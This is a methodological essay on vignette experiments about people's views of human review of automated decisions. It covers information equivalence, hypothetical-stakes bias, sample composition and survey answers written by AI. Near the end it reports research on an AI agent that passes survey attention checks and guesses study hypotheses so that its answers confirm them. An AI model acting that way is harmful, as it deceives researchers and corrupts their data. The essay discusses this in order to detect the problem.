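Even when a vignette states the facts about the review, readers who learn that a person was involved may also assume that the decision was more accurate or took longer, that someone sympathized with the applicant, or that the applicant had a better chance of success. Higher fairness ratings may come from these beliefs.

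Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, analyse the general form of this problem. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if readers of both have the same beliefs about its background, meaning the features that the factor under study does not affect. If K stands for these background beliefs, the condition for the loan vignette is:

Kᵢ(version A) = Kᵢ(version B) for every reader i.

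Random assignment does not ensure that the two groups differ only in their beliefs about the factor being studied, because the vignettes can change other beliefs too. If they do, the difference in ratings may not match that factor's effect in size or even direction. Dafoe and his co-authors found that only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of this problem.

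In their main example, from 2015, they asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support military force against an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some participants read that the country was a democracy, others that it was not. The researchers also ran placebo tests, which look for differences where there should be none, by asking what the country had been like ten years earlier. Participants who had read about a democracy were more likely to think that the country had been rich, mainly Christian and allied with the United States. The experiment had therefore changed participants' beliefs about more than the country's political system.

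The researchers tried three remedies. Asking participants to think about the situation in general terms did not help. Describing the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but not about wealth or religion. The best remedy was a story in which chance determined the political system. In the story, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. The army took over if the president died, and the country remained a democracy if the president survived.

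However, participants were less willing to attack a democracy in every version, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the assassination story. A failed placebo test is a reason to doubt an interpretation, but the finding may still hold.

In the loan vignette, a reader of version B might infer that the bank is small and old-fashioned, or that the application was unusually difficult and needed a person's attention. An employee's review causes neither of these things, so if either inference raises the fairness rating, the increase would be wrongly attributed to the review.

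Beliefs about accuracy need different treatment because a careful review may prevent mistakes. A participant who considers the reviewed decision fairer for that reason is responding to something that review can do. The same is true of beliefs about delay, empathy and the chance of success. These beliefs become a problem when the actual review does not provide what participants assumed, for example if they thought a 1.2-second check would catch errors.

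The study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach allows a rough estimate of how much depends on accuracy. They used a mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect into a part that runs through some other variable and a part that does not. The first part is the product of two numbers:

effect through accuracy = (change in perceived accuracy) × (change in fairness per point of accuracy).

Their analysis used an official working without an algorithm as the baseline, but their figures can also be applied to the oversight effect. Compared with full automation, high human involvement raised perceived accuracy by 0.37 points, and each additional point of accuracy was associated with about 0.60 more points of fairness. Multiplying the two gives 0.22 points, or about 40% of the 0.56-point oversight effect. For low involvement, the product is 0.18 × 0.60 = 0.11 points, about half of the 0.20-point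 effect.

The researchers did not randomise beliefs about accuracy, so these shares may be too high. Still, they suggest how much of the gain a bank could lose by describing its review honestly if its employees correct almost nothing, because part of the gain comes from expected accuracy.

Readers of a vignette may overrate even thorough human review. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that statistical models usually predict better than people do, yet their participants thought a human alone was about as accurate as an algorithm alone.

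### Beliefs about the reviewer

Readers also form an impression of the person doing the review. The holiday-rental study by Yurrita and colleagues examined this in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists and so could face a similar system. They sorted the interviewees' comments by whether they concerned the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the person affected) or integrity (adherence to acceptable principles). Nineteen interviewees judged ability by whether the AI worked alone or with civil servants, and 13 judged benevolence in the same way. Some expected civil servants to correct the system's errors. One mentioned that databases can be out of date and wanted owners to have a chance to defend themselves.

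These interviewees described a reviewer who has information the algorithm lacks and is willing to use it. Former employees of Cigna said its doctors did not even look at the patient records the company could have consulted.

Interviewees also raised two features of the AI system. Twenty judged integrity by the basis for the decision, and many wanted to know exactly which rule an owner had broken. Nine also considered where the data came from.

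The second stage was an experiment with 223 crowdworkers. The researchers varied the civil servant's involvement, the type of AI model (one that applied fixed rules or one that calculated a probability), and the source of its data (public registers or camera footage). Only the civil servant's involvement had a clear effect of its own on perceptions of the decision-maker. It increased perceived ability most, followed by integrity and benevolence, although the result for integrity came from an exploratory analysis. The type of model and the source of the data had no detectable effect on their own, despite their prominence in the interviews, but there were signs that they affected perceived integrity in combination.

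Participants' average rating of the city's benevolence rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, but stayed below the midpoint. The researchers suspect that people feel they have no alternative when they deal with a public authority, or that participants considered a warning letter too harsh.

Perceived ability and perceived integrity could each statistically account for the whole increase in fairness ratings. The researchers tested the two separately, so the results do not show which matters more.

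The experiment varied only the civil servant's role, and participants inferred the civil servant's ability and integrity from it. A city whose staff approve every case the AI flags could describe their role in the same words, but it should not expect the same reaction from people who know how its staff work.

### When a vague description is appropriate

A good defense of vague vignettes is that real decision letters are often just as vague. When Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test, it told the patient, Nick van Terheyden, that the test was not "medically necessary". A company doctor had signed the letter, and van Terheyden knew nothing of the system behind it. He appealed, but Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would do so after this kind of rejection. Most patients therefore probably learned nothing about the review beyond what was in their letter.

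An experiment that showed participants such a letter, with or without the doctor's signature, would represent recipients' situation well. Telling participants that the doctor had spent 1.2 seconds on the claim would make the experiment less realistic.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of experiment in a way that supports this reply. In some experiments, the real-world treatment is itself information, such as the name politicians give a welfare programme, and whatever people infer from that information is part of its effect. In others, researchers want to know how people react to a fact, such as whether a country is a democracy, and unintended inferences distort the answer. The experiment by Henning and Langenbach, in which people read official notices with or without a signature, is mostly of the first kind.

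Hermstrüwer and Langenbach use a similar argument to justify their vague description of the algorithm. They wanted to know how ordinary people react, and ordinary people are unlikely to know the technical details of a system that assists officials. But they described the official's role much more precisely than a real authority might. Their results are therefore better evidence of how people react to a procedure they understand than of how they react to the notices they get.

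A vague vignette can be a valid test of how people react to a notice, even if it is not a valid test of how they react to the review itself. To test reactions to a notice, the vignette's wording has to be close to the real one. People may react differently to "An employee reviewed the result" than to a doctor's signature under a letter that never mentions an algorithm.

Reactions to a notice may also change as people find out more. The vague wording made van Terheyden, a doctor himself, suspect that the signer had not taken much care. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. A fairness rating collected just after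 he opened the first letter could not have reflected his reactions to the appeal, the independent review or the payment.

If people approve of a review only because they do not know how superficial it is, the company can conclude that its notice is reassuring, but it cannot cite their approval as evidence that they find the review itself fair.

### The loan vignette with the missing facts

Suppose the researcher wants to know how customers would react to the review as the bank carries it out. Sentence B is then too short. A fuller version might read:

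> Imagine that you have applied to your bank for a loan of €10,000 to replace your car. On the bank's website you entered your income, your debts and your repayment history. A computer program assessed your application and recommended refusing the loan. An independent audit found that about 10 in every 100 refusals the program recommends are mistakes. [Text A: No employee looked at your application. The bank always follows the program's recommendation.] [Text B: Before the decision became final, a loan officer with five years' experience checked the recommendation. The officer spent about two minutes on it and saw the program's score and the information you had entered, but did not contact you. Loan officers can approve a loan that the program recommends refusing, but they then have to explain their reasons in writing. They do not have to give reasons if they agree with the program. The bank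 expects each officer to check about 200 applications a day. Officers change about 4 in every 100 refusals the program recommends.] Two days after you applied, the bank refused the loan.

The numbers are invented, and a researcher should replace them with the bank's own. The reversal rate and the one-sided duty to give reasons resemble the Polish system, and the daily target has a similar purpose to Cigna's scorecards.

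Both versions include the audit result and the two-day wait so that readers of version B do not have to guess whether the program is less reliable or the decision slower. The audit result also helps readers interpret the reversal rate, because "4 in every 100" alone could mean that the program rarely makes mistakes or that the officers rarely find them. Since the program makes about 10 mistakes in every 100 refusals and the officers reverse only 4, readers can work out that at least 6 mistakes remain.

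The longer text has drawbacks. Dafoe and colleagues warn that too much detail can tire readers and make a scenario implausible, and few banks would tell an applicant how many of the bank's refusals are wrong. The longer text also leaves readers to guess some details, such as whether the officer felt any sympathy for the applicant, so the researcher should still ask them what they assumed. To predict how customers will react to the bank's refusal letter, the researcher should instead use the letter's wording, even if it says only that an employee reviewed the result.

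## Checking the stakes: do answers about imagined decisions match real ones?

Even when a vignette describes the review accurately, its readers have nothing to lose. In *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed about 400 people in the UK fictional cases in which a computer decided against someone, for example by refusing a loan or a promotion. Participants rated whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The researchers acknowledged that these cases "lacked the first-person consequences and significance of a real world decision", and that participants could not request a human review or appeal.

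Vignette participants cannot actually ask for a review, and this matters as well as the lack of real consequences. A real applicant who asks for one finds out how long it takes, whether anyone listens and whether the decision changes, while a reader can only guess. Binns and colleagues dropped a standard question about whether people had been able to express their views, partly because participants found it hard to interpret in a hypothetical case. That question is relevant to oversight because human review is supposed to give people, among other things, a chance to be heard.

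None of this settles whether real consequences would make people care more about human review or less.

### Why people may misjudge an imagined decision

Employers increasingly use software to assign tasks and evaluate staff. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, propose three reasons why people who imagine being managed by an AI may react more negatively than people who are. In vignette studies, participants expect an AI manager to take away their autonomy and doubt that it could evaluate them properly. In case studies of organisations that already use such software, some workers feel empowered by it and trust its procedures.

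One reason is that people overestimate how strongly and how long an event will upset them, and underestimate how well they will adapt. Imagining a boss may make these errors worse, because people who picture themselves in a low-status position feel less in control and expect more hostility from others.

Another is media coverage. People who have never had an AI manager rely on what they have heard, much of it negative, such as reports that AI managers exploit workers in Amazon's warehouses.

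Finally, people may answer an easier question than the one the researcher asked. If asked how fair an AI manager would seem after six months, which is hard to predict, they may instead say how they feel today about switching from a human to an AI. This biases their answers towards whatever they are used to. The easier question is also unrealistic, since employers rarely give workers that choice.

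Both versions in the loan study end in a refusal, so readers who overestimate their anger may rate both lower than they would after a real refusal, leaving the difference between them unchanged. News stories about unfair algorithms would mainly lower the ratings of version A, in which the program decides alone. A reader who answers "Would I rather deal with a person?" instead of "How fair was this procedure?" would favour version B. Bad press and substitution could therefore exaggerate the oversight effect.

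The contrast with case studies does not prove that any of this happens, because case studies probably err in the other direction, as Dong and colleagues point out. Workers who fear for their jobs may claim to be satisfied, those who hated AI management may have left, and there is usually no comparable group with human managers. The gap between the two kinds of study combines the errors of both, so Dong and colleagues also ran an experiment with paid workers. In that experiment, perceived fairness did not differ significantly between AI and human management.

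### Bias in levels and bias in effects

An error that lowers every rating does less damage to a vignette experiment than one that lowers only some. Fitzgerald (2026) expresses this difference mathematically in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*.

Suppose the researcher could run the loan study with both imagined and real decisions, and randomly assign people to the four combinations of stakes and review. For each person, let Y be the fairness rating. Let D = 1 if an employee reviewed the refusal and 0 if not, and S = 1 if the decision is imagined and 0 if it is real. Then, apart from individual variation:

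Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S)

Here α is the average rating of a real refusal without review, and β₁ is the oversight effect when the decision is real. β₂ is the amount by which imagining the decision changes the rating of a refusal without review. β₃ is the amount by which imagining the decision changes the oversight effect. Some invented numbers show how these fit together:

| | Real decision (S = 0) | Imagined decision (S = 1) |
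|---|---|---|
| Without review (D = 0) | α = 3.9 | α + β₂ = 3.2 |
| With review (D = 1) | α + β₁ = 4.2 | α + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = 4.4 |
| Oversight effect | β₁ = 0.3 | β₁ + β₃ = 1.2 |
| Average rating | 4.05 | 3.80 |

The oversight effect is 1.2 points among people who imagine the decision but only 0.3 points among people who face it. The difference of 0.9 is β₃, the hypothetical bias in effects, which Fitzgerald calls interactive hypothetical bias. The hypothetical bias in levels is the difference between the average ratings:

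β₂ + E[D]β₃ = −0.7 + (0.5 × 0.9) = −0.25

E[D] is the share of participants who are in the review condition, which is one half in this example.

Averaging the two errors hides most of the problem because they have opposite signs. People who imagine the decision rate the unreviewed refusal 0.7 points too low and the reviewed one 0.2 points too high. With 100 people in each of the four groups and the standard deviation of 1.55 points used earlier, the 95% confidence interval for the bias in levels would run from about −0.55 to 0.05. A researcher who compared only the averages would find no significant difference between real and imagined decisions, even though the vignette made the oversight effect look four times too large.

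The reverse can also happen. If the imagined ratings were 3.2 without review and 3.5 with it, both would be 0.7 points too low, but the 0.3-point effect of oversight would be exactly right. The vignette would then be a good guide to what review adds, despite being a poor one to how customers feel about refusals.

Most experiments on hypothetical bias cannot estimate β₃ because they vary only the stakes. A study that gave every participant a refusal without review, and made the refusal real for half of them, would estimate β₂ but provide no evidence about review. Fitzgerald found that researchers often overlook this. Two studies of choices about risk and time had reported no significant bias in levels, and of the 46 articles that cited at least one of them, 15 did so to justify using data from purely hypothetical choices.

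The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Suppose a vignette study finds that people a bank has refused before care more about review than others. They may find the case easier to imagine because they have been through it, so the difference between the groups could be larger or smaller with real decisions, even if average ratings stayed the same.

Hypothetical stakes often bias the level of people's answers. Fitzgerald cites a review by Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in which 26 of 36 studies found that hypothetical stakes shifted the typical answer on at least one outcome. Meta-analyses suggest that people overstate what they would pay for public goods and similar benefits by 35% to 200%.

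Evidence on effects is much scarcer. Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and something else:

- Participants divided five euros between themselves and a stranger. They gave away over nine percentage points more of the money when the choice was hypothetical. The experiment also varied whether participants gave money to the stranger or took it from them. Hypothetical stakes changed the effect of this framing by an even larger amount, in the opposite direction, but the estimate was very imprecise.
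- Participants were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a yogurt when they did not really have to pay for it. The bias in the effect of a virtual-reality supermarket was less than a third as large and not statistically significant.
- Participants estimated quantities after seeing an arbitrary number, which tends to pull people's estimates towards it. Their answers were about six points higher, out of 100, when accuracy earned them nothing. The change in the arbitrary number's influence was not significant.

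These results support Fitzgerald's warning that the bias in levels poorly predicts the bias in effects. They are weak evidence that hypothetical stakes usually distort effects, because none of the three experiments found a clear bias in effects.

Estimating β₃ precisely would take many people because, with equal groups, its standard error is twice that of the bias in levels. The loan study would need about 1,200 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias in effects of 0.25 points, half the oversight effect in the original example.

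### Vignettes checked against real behaviour

Some researchers have compared people's answers to vignettes with what people do outside a survey. The most encouraging comparison comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on who could become a citizen. Before each vote, residents received a leaflet that briefly described the applicant, including age, sex, origin, education and language skills. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015) used these votes as a benchmark. In 2014, more than ten years after the referendums ended, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto asked 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities to accept or reject invented applicants with the same kinds of characteristics.

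In the real votes, country of origin mattered most. The rejection rate for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. How well the survey reproduced this depended on its format. Some participants read a paragraph about each applicant (a vignette), while others saw the characteristics in a table (a conjoint design). Some judged one applicant at a time, and others saw two together. Participants in the forced-choice format had to pick one of the two.

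| Format | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error | Effects that differed significantly from the real ones (out of 21) | Participants who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 4 | 56% |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 4 | 63% |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 6 | Not possible |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 7 | 70% |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 9 | 72% |
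| Paired conjoint, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 14 | Not possible |

The paired conjoint did best and almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. The single vignette, which looked most like the leaflets, showed no statistically clear penalty for any origin. It was also the worst of the five formats in the main sample at predicting which applicants voters had been most likely to reject. The loan vignette is a single vignette too, a format that Hainmueller and colleagues consider probably the most widely used in the social sciences.

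People who saw two applicants together seem to have paid more attention. Accepting every applicant can be a sincere choice, but it is also the easiest way to finish the survey. Participants who give the same answer whatever the text says pull the estimated effect towards zero. If 30% of the people in the loan study did this, an effect of 0.5 points among the others would appear as 0.35. The researcher could not easily detect this, because each person rates only one refusal.

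The survey was worse at predicting the overall rejection rate. The paired conjoint implied that voters would reject 21% of the applicants, but they actually rejected 37%. This error is harmless for a researcher who wants to know which characteristics matter, but it would be serious for one who wants to estimate how many applicants would become citizens.

A study of German employers found nearly the opposite pattern. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications for real apprenticeships and recorded the replies. Eight weeks later, they invited the same employers to an online survey, in which 480 employers each assessed eight similar applicants, this time knowing they were invented.

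The overall invitation rates were close, at 54% in reality and 59% in the survey, but the effects of applicants' characteristics differed. A Turkish name reduced the chance of an invitation by 7.0 percentage points in reality and by 0.1 points in the survey. Applicants who had dropped out of university were 2.8 points more likely than others to be invited in reality, a statistically insignificant difference, but 5.0 points less likely in the survey.

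Reluctance to admit to discrimination does not seem to explain the mismatch. Forster and Neugebauer expected that, because of this reluctance, the survey would work better for education, which is a less sensitive topic, and for employers who were less inclined to give socially acceptable answers, but it did not work better in either case. Employers who spent longer on the survey did not give more accurate answers, and the mismatch remained when the researchers compared only employers who had taken part in both stages. A lack of detail was not the problem either, since each vignette included a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate.

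In *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, Petzold and Wolbring randomly assigned 280 students to a survey or a field experiment. Students in the field experiment received an apparently misdirected email telling someone else they had won a scholarship. The others saw a picture of the email and rated how likely they would be to point out the mistake. In the survey, 66.5% of the answers were at the top of the scale, but only 37.9% of the students who received the email replied. However, the value of the scholarship and the winner's name (German or Arabic) had similar relative effects in both groups.

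These three studies support Fitzgerald's distinction between levels and effects. The employer survey came close to the real levels but failed to reproduce the effects, while the email study and the best Swiss format came close to the effects but missed the levels. A vignette study of human review therefore gains little credibility when its average fairness rating matches the average in a customer survey.

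The time and effort a decision takes may explain why some vignettes predict effects better than others. Replying to an email takes a minute and voting on a stranger's citizenship takes little effort, but an interview takes up an employer's time. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that vignettes may work better for decisions that take little of either. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* similarly argues that intentions may predict behaviour less well when people face a high personal risk or have little control. With so few studies, though, differences in topic and country could explain the pattern equally well.

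A survey about land disputes in rural China is more relevant to appeals and human review, because contesting a decision usually takes effort or money. In *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, Whiting and Ma (2020) surveyed 1,897 people in three provinces and compared what people said they would do in an invented dispute with what others had done in a real one. The share who said they would take legal action was substantially higher than the share who had done so, especially for burdensome action such as petitioning the government or going to court. A bank that uses a vignette to ask people whether they would appeal should expect a similar overestimate.

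Whiting and Ma also found that the vignettes gave significantly different results about how political connections and legal knowledge affect whether people take legal action. This finding is harder to interpret because researchers cannot randomly assign political connections, and people who have had a land dispute may differ from those who have not. Part of the discrepancy may therefore come from differences between the people rather than from the imagined stakes.

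### From fairness ratings to behaviour

The voters, employers and students in these studies were making decisions about someone else. Research on human review usually measures how people feel about a decision that affects them, so the closest parallel is research on job applicants.

*Applicant Reactions to Selection Procedures* (Hausknecht, Day and Thomas, 2004) combined results from 86 samples, in which some participants were applying for real jobs and others only imagined it. It examined 50 relationships, such as the one between perceived fairness and the intention to accept a job offer, and found that average correlations differed between real and hypothetical settings in 23. Links between fairness and intentions tended to be stronger when the application was hypothetical.

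This is a reason to be cautious about inferring behaviour from ratings of fairness, as in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's view that a high degree of human control is likely to reduce the risk of litigation. If fairness matters less to what real applicants intend to do, a half-point gain in rated fairness may prevent fewer complaints than one would predict from a vignette study. A real applicant may need the job too much to turn it down over an unfair test, or may have other applications under way and care little about this one.

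Another explanation is statistical. People who dislike an employer's methods may never apply, so the ratings of those who do apply vary less, which weakens the correlations. In addition, most participants in hypothetical settings were students, whereas many real applicants wanted police, civil service or temporary jobs. The comparison therefore mixes the stakes with other differences between studies, a weakness Fitzgerald objects to in general.

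Researchers developed vignettes to study judgements and attitudes, not to predict behaviour, and Forster and Neugebauer recommend that researchers continue to use them for the original purpose. A fairness rating is a judgement, so the failure of vignettes to predict whom employers invite does not discredit it. But readers' judgements may not match those of people whom a bank has really refused. To find out, researchers would have to collect the same ratings from both groups, with and without review. None of the studies that compared vignettes with real behaviour did this.

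### Imagined decisions do not always exaggerate

Vignette experiments can understate real effects, so their results are not reliable upper limits. Among the German employers, a real penalty of seven points disappeared in the survey, and the single-applicant vignettes in Switzerland also missed a large effect. Something similar could happen in the loan study if readers with nothing at stake do not care who made the decision.

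Kagan, Dada and Hathaway offer another reason for doubt in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*. They asked people online to choose between two ways of getting a problem solved. A live agent was certain to solve it, but only after a wait. A chatbot was available immediately but might fail, and the participant then had to queue for a live agent. Each participant made 33 choices, then had to sit through three of them in real time before receiving a fixed payment. The total wait averaged 40 seconds in one set of conditions and 80 seconds in the other.

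In both sets, participants chose the chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. Doubling the waits reduced its use by a further 4.4 percentage points on average. The researchers then kept the shorter waits and made the live agent more realistic. Replacing the agent's automated prompts with a research assistant who chatted with participants reduced chatbot use by 7.0 points. In another version, participants held down a button throughout their time with the agent, which was meant to make it feel more like a continuous conversation, and chatbot use fell by 9.9 points.

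People's reluctance about automation grew with more realism, which suggests that a short text may understate how much they prefer a human. If they disliked automation only because they were imagining it, more realism should have reduced their reluctance.

However, much of the reluctance came from a dislike of uncertainty and of being transferred between stages, rather than from a dislike of algorithms. Participants also avoided the two-stage option when the researchers removed any mention of a chatbot. When both options worked identically, about half the participants chose the chatbot.

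Labelling the options "chatbot" and "live agent" significantly reduced chatbot use only when the waits were long. Kagan and colleagues conclude that a dislike of algorithms can amplify people's reluctance when more is at stake. But the labels' estimated effects with short and long waits differ by 1.06 in log-odds, with a standard error of roughly 0.86, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The result for the button is also ambiguous, since participants may have found it easier to hold a button than to respond to repeated prompts.

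Participants who had used chatbots in everyday life chose the chatbot more often in the experiment. This fits Dong and colleagues' idea that people with no experience of an AI judge it more harshly, although people who already like chatbots may be more likely to use them.

Kagan and colleagues varied how long people had to wait and how realistic the agent seemed. All participants had to live through some of their choices, so S was 0 for everyone in Fitzgerald's notation. Because no group faced only imagined stakes, the experiments cannot estimate hypothetical bias, but they show that people's choices can depend on the size of a real consequence.

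### Higher stakes in the story

Vignette researchers often try to study stakes by changing the story. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, for example, oversight had no detectable effect whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. This result doesn't show that the effect of oversight is independent of real stakes, because those were the same for every participant, and nobody could lose a home.

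Raising the sum at stake in a story tests whether people think oversight is more important in serious cases. Researchers need a real decision to see how people react when they have something to lose, even if the stake is only a €2 bonus, which is tiny compared with an imagined home.

The two kinds of stakes could even have opposite effects. Readers may believe that an employee should check refusals of home loans but not of holiday loans, in which case the oversight effect would grow with the stakes in the story. A family that has just lost the house it wanted might consider the procedure unfair whether or not an employee was involved, and the effect would then shrink once the decision was real. But the family might instead see the employee as its last chance of a different answer and value the review more than any reader would.

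## Checking who took part: crowdworkers and people affected by decisions

Most participants in vignette experiments are crowdworkers, and few have been in the position of, say, a family judging a bank after losing its house. Critics sometimes dismiss a finding just because it comes from crowdworkers. They may mean that the sample contains the wrong mix of people, that participants answered carelessly or let a chatbot answer for them, or that they were judging a problem they did not face themselves. These objections need separate tests, because a sample that is fine in one respect can be useless in another. For instance, a perfectly representative panel of American adults would still include very few people who have waited for an asylum decision.

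### The mix of people

The research comes mainly from the United States. Starke and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of perceived fairness, and 23 of them took place there. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands had two each, and Germany, South Korea and China one each. Four studies covered several countries, and five did not state the country. Starke and colleagues ran their search in March 2021, before the large German studies by Kern and colleagues and by Henning and Langenbach appeared.

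Crowdworkers are probably also better educated and more used to computers than the average bank customer or benefit claimant. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 55% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and all of them earned money doing tasks online.

It is unclear how much these traits affect fairness ratings. In one study that Starke and colleagues reviewed, age and education made a difference but gender did not. Findings on technical knowledge are mixed. People who knew more about programming considered algorithms less fair in a study by Lee and Baykal (2017), but Araujo and colleagues found the opposite. Wang's participants with low computer literacy rated the algorithm 0.29 points lower than the other participants did.

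These are differences in the level of the ratings, which matter to someone who wants to know how fair people consider automated refusals. An unrepresentative sample distorts the oversight effect only if the effect itself varies with the trait. Suppose that half of the 800 readers in the loan study have a degree, compared with a quarter of the bank's customers, and that review matters more to people without one:

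| | Share of readers | Share of customers | Oversight effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 50% | 25% | 0.3 |
| No degree | 50% | 75% | 0.7 |

The study finds an average effect of 0.5 points, but the average among customers would be (0.25 × 0.3) + (0.75 × 0.7) = 0.6. With two groups, the error is the product of two differences:

error = (graduates' share of readers − their share of customers) × (effect among graduates − effect among others)

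= (0.50 − 0.25) × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.10

The error is zero if either difference is zero. Suppose instead that review added 0.5 points in both groups, but graduates rated both versions one point higher than other people did. The sample's average ratings would then overestimate those of the bank's customers by 0.25 points, but the estimated effect of oversight would be correct.

The researcher can correct the error in the table by reweighting. Each graduate counts as 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5 of a person and everyone else as 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5, which gives an effect of 0.6. This estimate is less precise, because reweighting raises the standard error from 0.11 to 0.12, as if the study had 640 readers instead of 800.

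Finding out whether the effect varies at all is harder. With 800 readers, the difference between 0.3 and 0.7 has a standard error of 0.22, so it would go undetected more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,900 readers. The lack of a significant difference between graduates and others in a study of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence that the effect is the same in both groups.

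Reweighting also assumes that crowdworkers without a degree react like customers without a degree, but the crowdworkers may react differently because they have chosen to earn money online. It cannot account for groups missing from the sample, such as customers who never use the internet.

There is some evidence that a sample's composition can change the effects found in an experiment as well as the average ratings. In Wang's experiment, failing lowered ratings by 1.14 points more among people without a bachelor's degree than among people with a postgraduate degree. The researchers tested 22 such interactions. Three were significant, when chance alone would produce about one, and this was the clearest. They did not test whether the effect of staff review varied with personal traits. Miller and Keiser's experiment on traffic enforcement is closer to the subject. Black participants preferred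 cameras to officers after seeing a picture of a mostly white force. Miller and Keiser could easily have missed that reaction in a sample with few black participants.

The Swiss citizenship study included a more direct test, in which university students and citizens of the municipalities that had held the votes took the same forced-choice survey. The students' answers matched the real votes much less closely than the citizens' did. Students were a poor substitute for these citizens, although crowdworkers are usually more varied than students at one university.

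The best available comparison on human oversight is between Kern and colleagues' random sample of Germans and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's American crowdworkers. The Germans gave much less favourable ratings, but both groups preferred an algorithm with a human decision-maker to an algorithm alone. This suggests the direction of the effect does not depend on using crowdworkers. The comparison is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the two studies also differed in country, scenarios and rating scale. Both countries are also wealthy Western democracies, and Starke and colleagues call for more research in places such as China and South Korea, where authorities and companies already use these systems widely.

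### Careless answers and chatbot answers

A well-chosen sample is no help if participants don't read the text. Wang and colleagues therefore required participants to answer quiz questions about the algorithm correctly before continuing. Only 11 of 590 people then failed an attention check that told them which answer to select. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may still have forgotten details by the time they rated fairness.

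Many researchers also admit only crowdworkers whose earlier work was almost always approved. This keeps out some careless people but favours professional respondents, who may have completed hundreds of surveys. Someone who has seen several vignettes about algorithms may guess that the sentence about the employee is the one that matters, and answer accordingly.

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, participants have also been able to hand the work to a language model. This can affect the result differently from carelessness. If a share q of the answers does not come from attentive people, then:

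measured effect = (1 − q) × (effect among attentive people) + q × (effect in the other answers)

People who click at random give the same ratings on average with or without human review, so if they make up 10% of the sample, a true effect of 0.5 points shrinks to 0.45. Answers written by a language model do depend on the vignette, and may vary with it more than people's answers do. If model-written ratings were 1.5 points higher with review than without, the same 10% would raise the measured effect to 0.60. Even if people did not care about review at all, the study would find an effect of 0.15.

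For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that uses a language model to complete surveys on its own. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. In an experiment about military strikes, similar to the one by Dafoe and colleagues, it correctly guessed the purpose of the study in 85% of trials when the target was a democracy and in 96% when it was not. An agent that identifies the hypothesis can produce answers that confirm it.

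The hypothesis of an oversight study is easy to guess, and language models have presumably been trained on many texts that recommend human oversight. They might rate the reviewed version of the loan vignette higher, or they might give both versions bland, positive ratings, which would shrink the effect. Janet Xu, who studies how survey participants use AI, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that widespread use could make human responses less varied. A researcher can cheaply check whether AI use is likely to increase or shrink the effect by having several models rate each version a few hundred times.

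### How common chatbot answers are

Estimates of AI use in surveys vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between people who use a model to help them answer, people who give an agent a link to a survey, and agents that operate on a survey platform without human involvement. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey, not that agents can maintain accounts on platforms that monitor their members. One of them works for Prolific, which recruits research participants, and another used to advise it.

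Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often crowdworkers use AI to answer surveys. In July and August 2025, they gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected participants of using AI if they had copied text from the survey and pasted in longer text from elsewhere, had pasted something for every open question, or admitted it. This applied to 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These figures come from groups of about 50, so the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be between 2% and 19%.

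The figure also depends on the criterion. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question. Some of them may have only been looking up a word.

For vignette experiments, whether models affect the ratings that participants click matters more than whether they affect written answers. Xu and Malkin's results suggest that many participants suspected of using models still clicked their answers themselves, and did so badly. Only 67% of the suspected users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although all the chatbots that the researchers tested got it right.

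Suspected users also gave significantly different answers to six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. This could reflect the views in model output, but careless clicking could explain it equally well. Most attentive people presumably object strongly to being filmed in their bedroom, so random answers would make the group look more comfortable with it.

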